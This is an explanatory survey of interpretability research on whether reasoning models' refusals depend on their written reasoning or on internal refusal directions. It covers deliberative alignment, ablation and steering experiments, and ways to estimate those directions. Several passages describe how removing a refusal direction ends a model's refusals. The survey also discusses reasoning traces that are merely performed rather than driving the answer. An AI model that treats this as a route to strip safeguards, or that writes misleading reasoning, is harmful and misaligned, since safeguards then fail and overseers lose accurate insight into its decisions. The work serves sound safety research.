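# Do AI models that deliberate before refusing depend on their internal safety mechanisms?

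## What it would mean for a refusal to depend on deliberation

A language model refuses when it declines a request instead of carrying it out. Developers train chat assistants to refuse so that people cannot use them for purposes such as fraud or making weapons. The user often sees only a sentence of apology. Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. On a doubtful request, the model may use the trace to consider what the user wants and which rule applies before declining.

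That reads like deliberation, but a refusal depends on deliberation only if different deliberation could have led to a different outcome. The same words could precede a refusal that something else had already caused. The most likely other cause is a mechanism inside the network, consisting of patterns of internal activity that track whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse it. Researchers can find and disturb these patterns, so experiments can provide evidence about what a refusal depends on.

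### Where a refusal can form

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from all the text before it. A chat model without a reasoning trace cannot reason in writing before it replies, because its first token is already part of the reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) therefore places the decision in such a model at the boundary between prompt and reply, since the first word, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", can already show whether the model is refusing.

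Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that much of the safety of chat models at the time depended on how their replies began. In the Llama and Gemma models they studied, safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, and had changed those of later tokens much less. Even a base model with no safety training was likely to continue safely if its reply began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

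According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, a reasoning model's refusal could form at the step from the prompt to the reasoning trace, at any point along the trace, or at the step from the trace to the final response. The model takes the whole trace as input when it writes the answer, so the trace can influence the answer, but the model's design doesn't guarantee that it does.

### Present in the network, or used by it

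Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, the list has 768 entries, according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Both read the stream and add their results to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, leaving out some rescaling:

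$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the numerical form of the input tokens, and the terms in brackets are what the two components of layer $k$ added.

The 768 numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction is an axis in that space, and it need not line up with any single coordinate. The point's position along a direction may track some property of the text, such as whether it is in French. A subspace is the span of several directions. Each component of a transformer reads from and writes to its own subspaces, so it can be unaffected by much of what the stream carries.

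The safety subspace consists of the directions that researchers suspect carry the computation that leads to refusal. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which pushes a model towards or away from refusal may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal, and undiscovered structures may also contribute.

Researchers often look for information in the stream with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the information is there. Belinkov (2021) reviewed the technique in *Probing Classifiers* and asked whether the model uses the information a probe finds, which early work had largely taken for granted.

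A network's output may not depend on a value that can be read from its internal units. An appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that adds three digits using three internal units, which hold the sum of the first two digits, the sum of all three, and the last digit. The output copies the full sum and gives the other two units a weight of zero. Given 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two digits perfectly, and the 5 seems to be an intermediate step in computing 9. But if the 5 is replaced with any other number, the output is still 9.

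To show that a model uses the information in an activation, researchers must change the activation, leave everything else alone, and observe the output. Barez and colleagues describe two main ways to do this. Researchers can remove the information that a probe has found, or they can transplant it from the model's run on one input into its run on another. If behaviour stays the same after removal, the model may still have been using the information, because it may hold a second copy or reach the same result along another path. A refusal therefore causally relies on a mechanism if disabling or altering that mechanism would have changed the refusal, after allowing for backups elsewhere in the network.

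The same standard applies to the trace. A sentence about harm can appear in the trace without affecting the refusal, so testing whether the refusal depends on it requires changing the sentence and checking whether the model still refuses.

### Why people expect refusals to rest on reasons

The expectation comes in large part from a training method called deliberative alignment. Melody Guan and colleagues introduced it in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) to address two faults they saw in earlier safety training. Models had to respond instantly, without time to reason through borderline cases. They were also never shown the safety rules and had to infer them from large sets of labelled examples.

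The developers start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They give it prompts along with the text of the relevant safety policy, and it produces reasoning traces that refer to the policy, followed by answers. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and train the reasoning model to reproduce the traces and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it without being given the text. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts, a judge model with access to the policy scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, the judge receives the prompt and the final response at this stage but not the trace. This is a precaution against teaching the model to write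 reasoning that merely earns a high score.

A model with this training has learned the rules as text and has practised applying them in writing. OpenAI reported that o1, one of the models it trained this way, resisted more malicious requests and refused fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o and other models of the time, as one would hope from a model that considers each case. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) dispute the general belief that thinking gives a model a space to check its planned answer against its safety principles, partly because they could often predict the outcome from the activations before the model had written any visible reasoning.

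Training does not settle whether a refusal depends on deliberation. In the supervised stage, the model learns to produce a trace and an answer that go together. When the request alone makes the right answer plain, the model can fit those examples by learning to draw the answer from the trace, or by learning separately to discuss policy in the trace and to refuse harmful requests. In the reinforcement stage, the model is rewarded for its response, however it arrived at it. This favours using the trace where it helps, presumably on borderline and disguised requests. There is little such pressure on flagrant requests, which the model would refuse anyway.

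In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small student models on policy-based traces from stronger reasoning models. The students learned the reasoning patterns but still gave unsafe answers to some harmful queries, often with reasoning included. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each query, a significant share of the failed queries got a safe response more than half the time. The unsafe responses were also closer, in token probabilities, to what the student would have written before the training. The failure rates do not carry over to o1, because it learned from its own traces rather than those of other models.

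The difference in training matters for much of the evidence, because outside researchers can examine the internals only of models whose weights are public. Of the four such models that Yamaguchi and colleagues examined, only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had gone through deliberative alignment. The other three had learned to write traces by distillation, which means imitating the output of a larger model.

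### Four ways to arrive at the same refusal

Suppose a school runs a tutoring model under a rule that it may help with graded work but may not write it. A pupil asks for a finished essay on the tides. In its reasoning trace, the model writes that the essay counts towards a grade, restates the rule, considers whether an outline would be acceptable, and concludes that it should decline the essay and offer the outline. It then does so. Suppose also that researchers have found an internal mechanism that responds to requests that break the school's rules, and that this mechanism serves as the safety subspace. At least four causal structures could produce this exchange, and the pupil would see the same words in every case.

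In a *chain*, the internal mechanism shapes the trace and the trace determines the answer. The mechanism responds to the request for graded work by steering the trace towards the rule, and the model declines because of what it has written. Replacing the trace with one in which the model concludes that the essay is for a hobby makes it write the essay. Disabling the mechanism before the trace begins has the same effect, because the trace then never reaches the rule.

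The trace may instead be a *by-product*, which makes the deliberation merely performed. The mechanism produces the refusal directly and the trace has no effect on it, so replacing the trace would not change the refusal. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found signs of something like this outside safety. They could predict chat models' final answers well on most tasks from activations at the last token before the reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction their probe had found often flipped the answer. For most of the models and tasks, it did so much more often than an equal push in an unrelated direction. The early state of the network therefore evidently affects the answer. But the push may change the answer by changing the reasoning that follows, so flipped answers alone do not show whether the reasoning is a by-product or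 part of a chain that leads to the answer.

In a *bypass*, the reverse case, the trace determines the answer, but through parts of the network outside the suspected mechanism. After writing that the rule forbids a finished essay, the model follows that sentence much as it would follow any other instruction in its context. The model still refuses when the mechanism is disabled, but stops refusing when the trace is swapped. The trace still acts through activations, since the model has no other way to take in its own text, but these are not the activations the researchers had picked out.

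Under a *joint cause*, the mechanism makes a refusal more likely whatever the trace contains, and the trace makes it more likely still or harder to reverse. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) concluded this about a distilled DeepSeek model in *Beyond a Single Direction*. By changing the model's activations, they reversed some refusals with the original trace in place, and considerably more after removing the trace.

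*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes similar structures linking a problem's instruction, the written steps and the answer, and tests for them in arithmetic by altering one element at a time. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 74 per cent of a set of mathematical word problems, but only 2 per cent when the researchers replaced the numbers in its written steps with wrong ones, so its answers to these problems came from the steps. On long addition it scored 78 per cent, and still scored 76 per cent with corrupted steps, but a hint in the instruction towards a wrong answer reduced its score to 23 per cent. Although the model wrote out the addition digit by digit, its answers hardly depended on that working. One model can thus have different structures for different tasks, and there is no obvious reason why refusals should be more uniform.

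*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to reasoning models. Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers came closer to a chain, while distilled models were often no better than ordinary chat models. DeepSeek-R1, one of the first group, writes a long thinking passage, then a set of explicit steps, then its answer. Randomising the thinking while keeping the steps fixed made no significant difference on any reported task, whereas randomising the steps cut accuracy on addition from almost 100 per cent to 28 per cent. Because the steps were kept fixed, the first test could not detect any influence the thinking had on the answer through them. The tasks were all mathematical and logical problems, so the method is more likely to apply to refusals than the numbers are.

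### Two questions that are easy to run together

The tutoring example raises the separate questions of whether the refusal relies on the safety subspace and whether it relies on the written deliberation. The answers differ among the four structures.

| Structure | Does the refusal rely on the safety subspace? | Does it rely on the written trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Yes, by way of the trace | Yes |
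| By-product | Yes | No |
| Bypass | No | Yes |
| Joint cause | Yes, in part | Yes, in part |

Researchers have proposed testing reliance by ablation, which means removing the suspected directions and checking whether behaviour changes. This directly tests only whether the refusal depends on the safety subspace. If the refusal disappears, the model's reasoning may have contributed to it or may have been a by-product with no effect. If the refusal survives, the deliberation may have played no part, or it may have produced the refusal by bypassing the subspace. Testing whether the refusal depends on the deliberation trace requires changing the trace.

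Even with both answers, a chain is hard to distinguish from a joint cause, because each involves both the subspace and the trace. One way to tell them apart is to disable the mechanism after the model has written its trace, leaving the text unchanged. In a chain, the mechanism has already had its effect by then, so the tutor still declines to write the essay. With a joint cause, disabling the mechanism removes one of the causes of the refusal, so the tutor may write the essay.

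## The ablation test and what each result would show

Two models can refuse the same harmful requests for different reasons. One may detect harmful intent however the user words it, while the other reacts to particular words and fails when they change. Refusal rates do not distinguish the two, so Abreu Filho, in *The Invariant Energetic Cost of Constraint Persistence* (January 2026), proposed comparing a model with a copy of itself that lacks its safety direction. The copy differs from the original only in what the researcher has removed, whereas any other baseline, such as the base model before safety training, would also differ in its training and perhaps in its size and design.

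### Comparing a model with an ablated copy

The researcher first estimates a direction that separates harmful requests from benign ones and scales it to length one. Call it $v$. At chosen layers and token positions, the ablated copy replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far $h$ extends along $v$. Subtracting $(h \cdot v)v$ from $h$ leaves only the part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$.

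In a two-dimensional example, $h = (3, 1)$ and $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, which has length one because $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. Then $h \cdot v = 3 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 3$, so the copy subtracts $3v = (2.4, 1.8)$ and $h' = (0.6, -0.8)$. The dot product of $h'$ with $v$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so $h'$ has no component along $v$. Removing this one direction changes both coordinates because $v$ is not parallel to either axis. The operation predates the proposal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied it at every layer and token position of ordinary chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

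Abreu Filho's addition is a quantity called friction, meant to capture the extra work a model does to uphold a constraint. Let $f$ be some measure of the cost of processing a prompt $x$, such as the average time per token, the number of arithmetic operations or the size of the activations. Friction is the difference between the intact model $M$ and the ablated copy:

$$\Delta\Phi(x) = f(M, x) - f(M_{\neg\text{safety}}, x)$$

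If $f$ is the length of the activation, the intact model in the example scores $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ and the copy scores 1, so the friction is about 2.16. A robustly aligned model should show more friction on a harmful request than on a harmless one of matching length, vocabulary and style, with the friction peaking where the prompt turns harmful.

Some of these measures look like poor candidates. A standard transformer performs roughly the same number of operations per token whatever the text is about, so counting operations would show almost no friction on any request. Activation length is biased toward a positive result if the researcher measures it where the ablation acts. Removing a component can only shorten a vector, and the researcher picked $v$ because harmful requests extend further along it.

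The proposal combines friction with entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain. It is one bit when two tokens are equally likely, and two bits when four are. The two quantities give four cells:

| | Low friction | High friction |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | Reflexive or cached refusal, likely to be brittle | Robust refusal, "deliberative and decisive" |
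| High entropy | Unconstrained, unsafe or easily jailbroken | Conflicted and inconsistent |

Neither quantity involves the reasoning trace, so the word "deliberative" goes beyond what they measure. A by-product refusal would fall into the same cell if the internal mechanism were strongly active and the outcome nearly certain, even though the written reasoning contributed nothing.

Abreu Filho considers that a model might simulate deliberation without depending on any safety mechanism, and calls this "theatrical friction". The ablation is supposed to detect this. If removing the safety direction changes neither the model's behaviour nor its friction, the friction probably did not show that the model was enforcing a constraint. Abreu Filho also acknowledges that the computation may have taken another route, which weakens the inference considerably.

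The January paper is a proposal with no experiments. Abreu Filho's April revision, *Harm-Conditioned Computational Friction as a Contrastive Diagnostic of Safety Representations* (2026), added a small experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a chat model with about half a billion parameters. It used ten sets of three prompts (neutral, borderline and abstractly harmful), five to find the direction and five to test it. The revision also corrected the ablation formula, which disturbed neutral prompts if they lay far in the direction opposite $v$. The new version removes only the amount along $v$ that exceeds the average for neutral prompts. If that average were 1, the ablation would subtract $2v$ from the $h$ above instead of $3v$, leaving $(1.4, -0.2)$.

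On the test prompts, the ablation shifted the model's next-token probabilities more for harmful requests than for neutral ones. The gap in KL divergence, a standard measure of the shift, was 0.25 between harmful and neutral requests and 0.05 between borderline and neutral ones. But when Abreu Filho swapped the harmful and neutral labels before building the direction, the ablation shifted the probabilities more for neutral prompts, by almost the same margin. The method therefore picks up whatever contrast the researcher labels. In an earlier run, a mistake had cut the harmful prompts to three characters, and the apparent effect was very large.

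None of this measured whether the model refused. In the revision, Abreu Filho drops the four-cell table and the claim about theatrical friction, and warns that a positive effect "does not automatically imply causal safety reliance". He was right to make these changes, but the original inference will tempt anyone who removes a safety direction from a reasoning model.

### What the four structures predict

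A little notation helps. Let $R(s, t)$ be the probability that the model refuses, where $s$ is 1 if the safety mechanism is active and 0 if it is silent or removed, and $t$ is the trace. Let $T(s)$ be the trace that the model writes for itself in state $s$. The unmodified model refuses a harmful request with probability $R(1, T(1))$. Researchers can compare this with three interventions:

- *Free ablation* removes the safety directions before the trace begins and lets the model write a new trace, giving $R(0, T(0))$.
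- *Fixed-trace ablation* removes the directions but keeps the original trace, giving $R(0, T(1))$.
- *Trace replacement* leaves the network alone and supplies a trace $t^*$ that reaches the opposite conclusion, giving $R(1, t^*)$.

| Structure | Free ablation | Fixed-trace ablation | Trace replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Refusal changes | No change | Refusal changes |
| By-product | Refusal changes | Refusal changes | No change |
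| Bypass | No change | No change | Refusal changes |
| Joint cause | Partial effect | Partial effect | Partial effect |

The predictions follow from what $R$ depends on. In a chain or a bypass, $R$ depends only on the trace. In a by-product it depends only on the mechanism, and in a joint cause it depends on both. A chain and a bypass differ only in $T(0)$, the trace that the ablated model writes, which reaches the original conclusion in a bypass but not in a chain. Therefore, of the three interventions, only free ablation distinguishes a chain from a bypass.

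Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that the choice between letting later parts of a network recompute and holding them fixed corresponds to the statistical distinction between total and controlled direct effects. Free ablation measures something like the total effect, which includes whatever the mechanism does through the trace, while fixed-trace ablation measures something like the controlled direct effect, which excludes that contribution.

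A single request is either refused or not, so a partial effect of ablation appears as a change in the refusal rate, which needs careful interpretation. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that disabling 250 learned features of the activations in Gemma-2-9B, a chat model without a reasoning trace, cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 per cent to 55 per cent. Disabling random features made no difference. The fall might mean that every refusal depended partly on the features and became less certain without them, or that some refusals depended wholly on the features and others not at all. Sampling many answers to each request would help to distinguish these explanations.

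Abreu Filho's protocol does not handle a written trace separately, so running it as usual on a reasoning model amounts to free ablation. If the refusal disappears, that does not change the relative odds of a chain and a by-product, because the result was equally likely under both. It therefore does not show that the deliberation is genuine.

A null result does not show that the deliberation is theatrical, either. The only structure in the table that predicts an unchanged refusal is the bypass, in which the trace determines the answer. If the deliberation were theatrical, the answer would come from the question alone, a structure that is not in the table and is close to what Fu and colleagues call isolation. Some other part of the network would then produce the refusal, and neither the removed directions nor the trace would affect it. Free ablation cannot distinguish this structure from a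 bypass.

A refusal that disappears under free ablation can count for or against real deliberation, depending on what the researcher believed beforehand. Suppose she gives a chain a probability of 40 per cent, a by-product 20 per cent and a bypass 40 per cent, ignoring joint causes for simplicity. The trace matters in a chain or a bypass, so she starts out 80 per cent confident that it does. The vanished refusal rules out the bypass and leaves the chain twice as likely as the by-product, so her confidence falls to 67 per cent. If she had instead given half of the bypass's share to isolation, which this test cannot distinguish from a bypass, her confidence would have risen from 60 per cent to the same 67.

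The same ambiguity arises when researchers trace how a network's components affect its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) contrasts a component that affects the output only through a second component with one that also affects it directly. If researchers change the first component and let everything after it recompute, they can't tell which arrangement they have. To distinguish the two, they must control which paths the change can take.

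For refusals, the ablation test needs two additional interventions, trace replacement and fixed-trace ablation. Trace replacement distinguishes a chain from a by-product, and a bypass from isolation. Fixed-trace ablation distinguishes a chain from a joint cause. Yang and colleagues ran similar versions of all three interventions on their distilled DeepSeek model, though they steered activations instead of removing a direction.

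### What the predictions assume

The fixed-trace column depends on the strong assumption that the model can read its own trace without the removed directions. Suppose the tutoring model is a chain, and its trace ends by concluding that the essay would break the school's rule. To act on that conclusion, the model has to represent what it means, and it may well do so with the same directions that responded to the pupil's request. Removing those directions everywhere would then stop the conclusion from affecting the model's answer, and the refusal would disappear even with the trace held fixed. The same would happen with a bypass, since it also depends on reading the conclusion. A chain, a bypass and a joint cause could then all respond to all three interventions, and the table would no longer distinguish them.

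Restricting the ablation to the answer tokens only partly helps. The model does some of its reading at those tokens, so the ablation may still remove too much. It may now also remove too little, because attention can still retrieve information that the intact mechanism left at earlier tokens.

Researchers could check more directly whether the ablated model can still act on a written conclusion. They could supply some traces that end with a decision to decline because an attachment is missing, and others that end with a decision to decline because the request breaks a rule. If the ablated model declines in the first case but not the second, the ablation has probably damaged its reading of the trace. If it declines in both cases, the fixed-trace result would be much easier to trust.

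The interpretations in the table also depend on the assumptions that the ablation disables the whole mechanism, that no backup route takes over, and that the model's unrelated abilities survive. Abreu Filho recommended checking for lost capabilities and repeating the test at different layers and strengths. The method used to disable a component can also affect the results considerably. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of disturbing a prompt to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Random noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping in a different subject did. They suspected that the noise was pushing the model outside its normal operation. Setting a direction to zero could do the same, because zero may not be a neutral value for that direction. The correction in Abreu Filho's April revision partly addresses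 this problem.

Trace replacement can also mislead, because the model may disregard a trace it would never have written. It then still refuses, and the trace seems to have no effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that artificial edits to reasoning had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks compared with resampling, where the model writes many continuations and the researcher selects one with the desired property. A replacement taken from another of the model's own runs is therefore better evidence than one a researcher writes. For a flagrant request, however, the model may never write a trace in favour of complying.

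Researchers must also decide what counts as a changed refusal. Yang and colleagues tested two ways of detecting their reasoning model's refusals against 50 hand-labelled responses. A search for stock phrases detected only 36 per cent of the refusals, while a dedicated classifier model detected 84 per cent. In the Gemma experiment, counting phrases overstated the change. For prompts about the model itself, disabling a different set of features cut the refusal rate from 100 to 35 per cent by that count. When a language model was used to judge the responses, outright refusals fell only from 65 to 40 per cent, and deflections rose from 35 to 50 per cent. The model had mostly changed how it declined, and it disclosed little more than before.

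### Removing a direction and adding it

Ablation tests whether a mechanism is *necessary* for a refusal, meaning that the refusal would not occur without it. The test uses requests that the model refuses. Steering towards refusal, by adding the direction, tests whether the mechanism is *sufficient*, meaning that activating it makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other.

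Suppose the tutoring model declines only if its internal mechanism is active and its trace also concludes that it should decline. Removing the mechanism then ends the refusal, but adding it during a harmless request has no effect as long as the trace still concludes that the model should help. In this case, the mechanism is necessary but not sufficient for refusal. Now suppose either condition is enough. Removing the mechanism then has no effect if the trace still concludes that the model should decline, but adding it makes the model refuse a harmless request. In this case, the mechanism is sufficient but not necessary.

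The gap between the two tests has a simple form. Write $t_r$ for a trace that concludes in favour of refusing and $t_c$ for one that concludes in favour of complying. Removal measures $R(1, t_r) - R(0, t_r)$, and addition measures $R(1, t_c) - R(0, t_c)$. The difference between them is the interaction:

$$I = R(1, t_r) - R(0, t_r) - R(1, t_c) + R(0, t_c)$$

If the refusal needs both conditions, $I = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. If either is enough, $I = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. The two tests agree only when $I$ is zero, which means the mechanism adds the same amount to the chance of refusal whether the trace favors refusing or complying.

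In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for a component and the rest of its network, and the interaction is often substantial. They ranked the attention heads (the units that make up an attention module) of GPT-2 medium by how much each mattered for completing a sentence with the right name, once by disrupting each head and once by restoring it. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15.

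Changing one thing at a time can also miss interactions. If either the directions or a refusing trace is enough to produce a refusal, the model will still refuse under fixed-trace ablation and under trace replacement, and only doing both at once reveals that the refusal depended on them. Kadu and colleagues looked for interactions between pairs of components in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they had predicted showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when they changed both components together as when they changed one at a time. Ideally, researchers would add a fourth intervention to the three in the table, one that both removes the directions and supplies a complying trace.

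Removing a direction and adding it also differ arithmetically. If the activations for two requests have components of 3 and −1 along $v$, ablation sets both to 0, erasing any difference between the requests along that direction. Adding $2v$ changes them to 5 and 1, which preserves the difference but may produce values that no real request does. Successful steering by addition therefore shows what effect the direction can have at that strength, which may not be the effect it has in an ordinary refusal.

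Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 chat models and called their direction "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal. After they added it, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Other experiments have found one property without the other. COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) describes features in GPT-OSS-20B that respond only to harmful prompts. When the researchers removed these features, the refusals disappeared, but injecting them into benign prompts had no effect even at high strength. The features appear to be inputs to the decision, with something else also required for the model to refuse.

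*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding each of several geometrically distinct directions to a model's activations raised refusal rates by similar amounts, and that the main difference was how the model phrased its refusals. All of these directions pass the test for sufficiency, so the test can't identify which of them the model uses without steering.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, studied the asymmetry using questions with two possible answers. They told Qwen2.5-7B either to answer or to withhold the answer, then copied activations between the two runs. Copying from the answering run at a single token position released the withheld answer every time. Copying in the other direction at one position never produced an explicit refusal, but copying at three positions did so in 84 per cent of cases. When they instead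 added the average difference between the runs, a modest amount stopped all the answers, but it took four times as much to bring explicit refusals to 84 per cent. Suppressing an answer is evidently different from producing an explicit refusal, at least when the model is withholding because it was instructed to.

Neuroscientists draw the same distinction between silencing a brain region and stimulating it. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which several studies had found to be unnecessary for retrieving memories. A researcher relying only on those studies might never have discovered that activating it can be sufficient for retrieval. Grobstein, quoted in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, stated that lesions can prove that the surviving circuitry is adequate for a behaviour, but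 not that any circuit is necessary for it. Similarly, a refusal that survives ablation shows that the rest of the model can refuse without the removed directions, but not whether the intact model was using them.

Researchers also need to test whether the reasoning trace is necessary for a refusal and whether it is sufficient. To test necessity, they can give the model a complying trace for a harmful request and see whether it still refuses. To test sufficiency, they can give it a refusing trace for a harmless request. A model might follow the refusing trace and decline to help with a cake recipe, yet still refuse to help with fraud whatever its trace concludes.

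## Finding and removing the directions thought to carry safety

The ablation test removes a direction, and its result applies only to that direction. To find one, researchers choose which requests to compare and where in the network to compare them. They can then remove it in several ways. On OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, one way of removing the refusal direction ended refusals and another made them more common.

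### Comparing two sets of requests

Most studies estimate the direction with a *difference of means*. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and recorded the residual stream at a given layer and token position. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

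Here $H$ is the harmful set, $B$ is the benign set, and $h(x)$ is the activation for request $x$. If the two averages are $(11, 7)$ and $(7, 4)$, then $r = (4, 3)$. Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives $(0.8, 0.6)$, the $v$ of the earlier example. The length measures how far apart the averages are. Arditi and colleagues added $r$ at its full length to steer the model towards refusing harmless requests.

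The subtraction keeps only what differs on average between the two sets. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so $r$ mixes harmfulness with refusal. It can also pick up incidental differences between the two lists. If the harmful requests were mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, $r$ would partly separate commands from questions.

The mixture a direction captures depends on which sets of prompts are contrasted. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorted prompts by whether the model had refused them, which ties the direction more closely to behaviour. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) paired each refused request with a writing request of the same form and subject, so that form and subject would largely cancel. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used "request-twins" for the same reason.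 In a typical pair, one user wants help embezzling an employer's funds and the other wants help managing them honestly.

The fitting method seems to be less of a problem than the choice of examples to contrast. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared six methods on 12 models, and three of the methods recovered stable harm directions from 100 labelled examples of each class. But a direction can be stable because the two sets of examples always differ in the same irrelevant way.

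### Choosing a layer and a token

The subtraction gives a different candidate direction at every layer and token position. Chat templates put a few fixed tokens between the request and the reply, and Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate for each of these tokens at each layer. They used 32 more requests of each type to pick the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little change to other behaviour. The best position varies between models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found it at the last token of the prompt in one model, the fourth from last in another and the eighth from last in a third.

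This procedure selects a direction because removing it stops refusals, which is the same effect the ablation test is meant to detect. Testing on new requests guards against choosing a direction that worked only by chance, but removing the chosen direction may still stop refusals for a reason unrelated to recognising harm.

Reasoning models make it harder to choose the token position at which to read activations. The trace differs in length and wording from one request to the next, so tokens after the prompt no longer line up across requests. *From Latents to Wires* reads activations at the token that closes the trace. Other options are to read them at the end of the prompt or average them over the whole trace.

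Activations at the end of the prompt reflect only what the network has computed from the request, while those at the end of the trace can also reflect the conclusion that the model has just written. Suppose the tutoring model from the earlier example is a bypass, which declines because it reads its own conclusion. A direction taken from the end of its traces may represent the presence of a written decision to decline. Removing that direction would end the refusal and make the bypass look like a chain or a by-product. An average over the trace may mostly track vocabulary, because traces about harmful requests probably mention rules and harm throughout.

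Reblitz-Richardson tested directions from all three positions on GPT-OSS-20B, the model that went through deliberative alignment. Removing the end-of-prompt direction changed 4 per cent of refusals into coherent answers, and removing the direction from the last reasoning token changed none. Removing the direction averaged over the reasoning trace ended 88 per cent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues ended most of the same model's refusals with directions from either the prompt or the trace, so position alone does not explain the results.

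Position also affects how similar two directions appear. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.98 between the harm and refusal directions at the last token of the request, and 0.49 within the trace. The 0.98 means little because the two directions came from overlapping sets of requests.

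### Recognising harm and refusing

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need cases where a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared both kinds with the usual cases at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without the template's closing tokens, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

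At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so those for a harmful request that the model went on to accept still resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model accepted or refused, and the activations for the same request resembled those for accepted harmless ones. However, the model might have misclassified requests like this one by the end of the prompt, in which case the second grouping would also reflect the model's classification of harmfulness.

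Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a causal test. They followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Steering the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". When they gave the model the request without the follow-up question, steering along either direction could make it refuse.

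The test shows that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement, because a refusal might also begin with "No", so a push towards refusing words could hide a change of judgement. The harmfulness result has not fully held up. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33 per cent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 23 per cent, but it fell to zero in a repeat where the push was the same size as in a random-direction control.

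Other studies place recognition and refusal at different depths. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, report that the two signals are entangled in early layers and become independent in deep ones. *HARC* (2026) also found that the cosine similarity between them changes with depth in Llama-3.1-8B. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 base models with their chat versions and attributed recognition and refusal to different components. In the base models, attention already carried the stronger signals of harm, especially in early layers. In the chat versions, MLPs contributed most of the signal that distinguished refused requests. Intervening on attention shifted the refusal signal, and restoring the original MLP outputs removed much of that shift. This division is not universal, since Reblitz-Richardson attributed only 38 per cent of the signal in OLMo-3 to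 MLPs.

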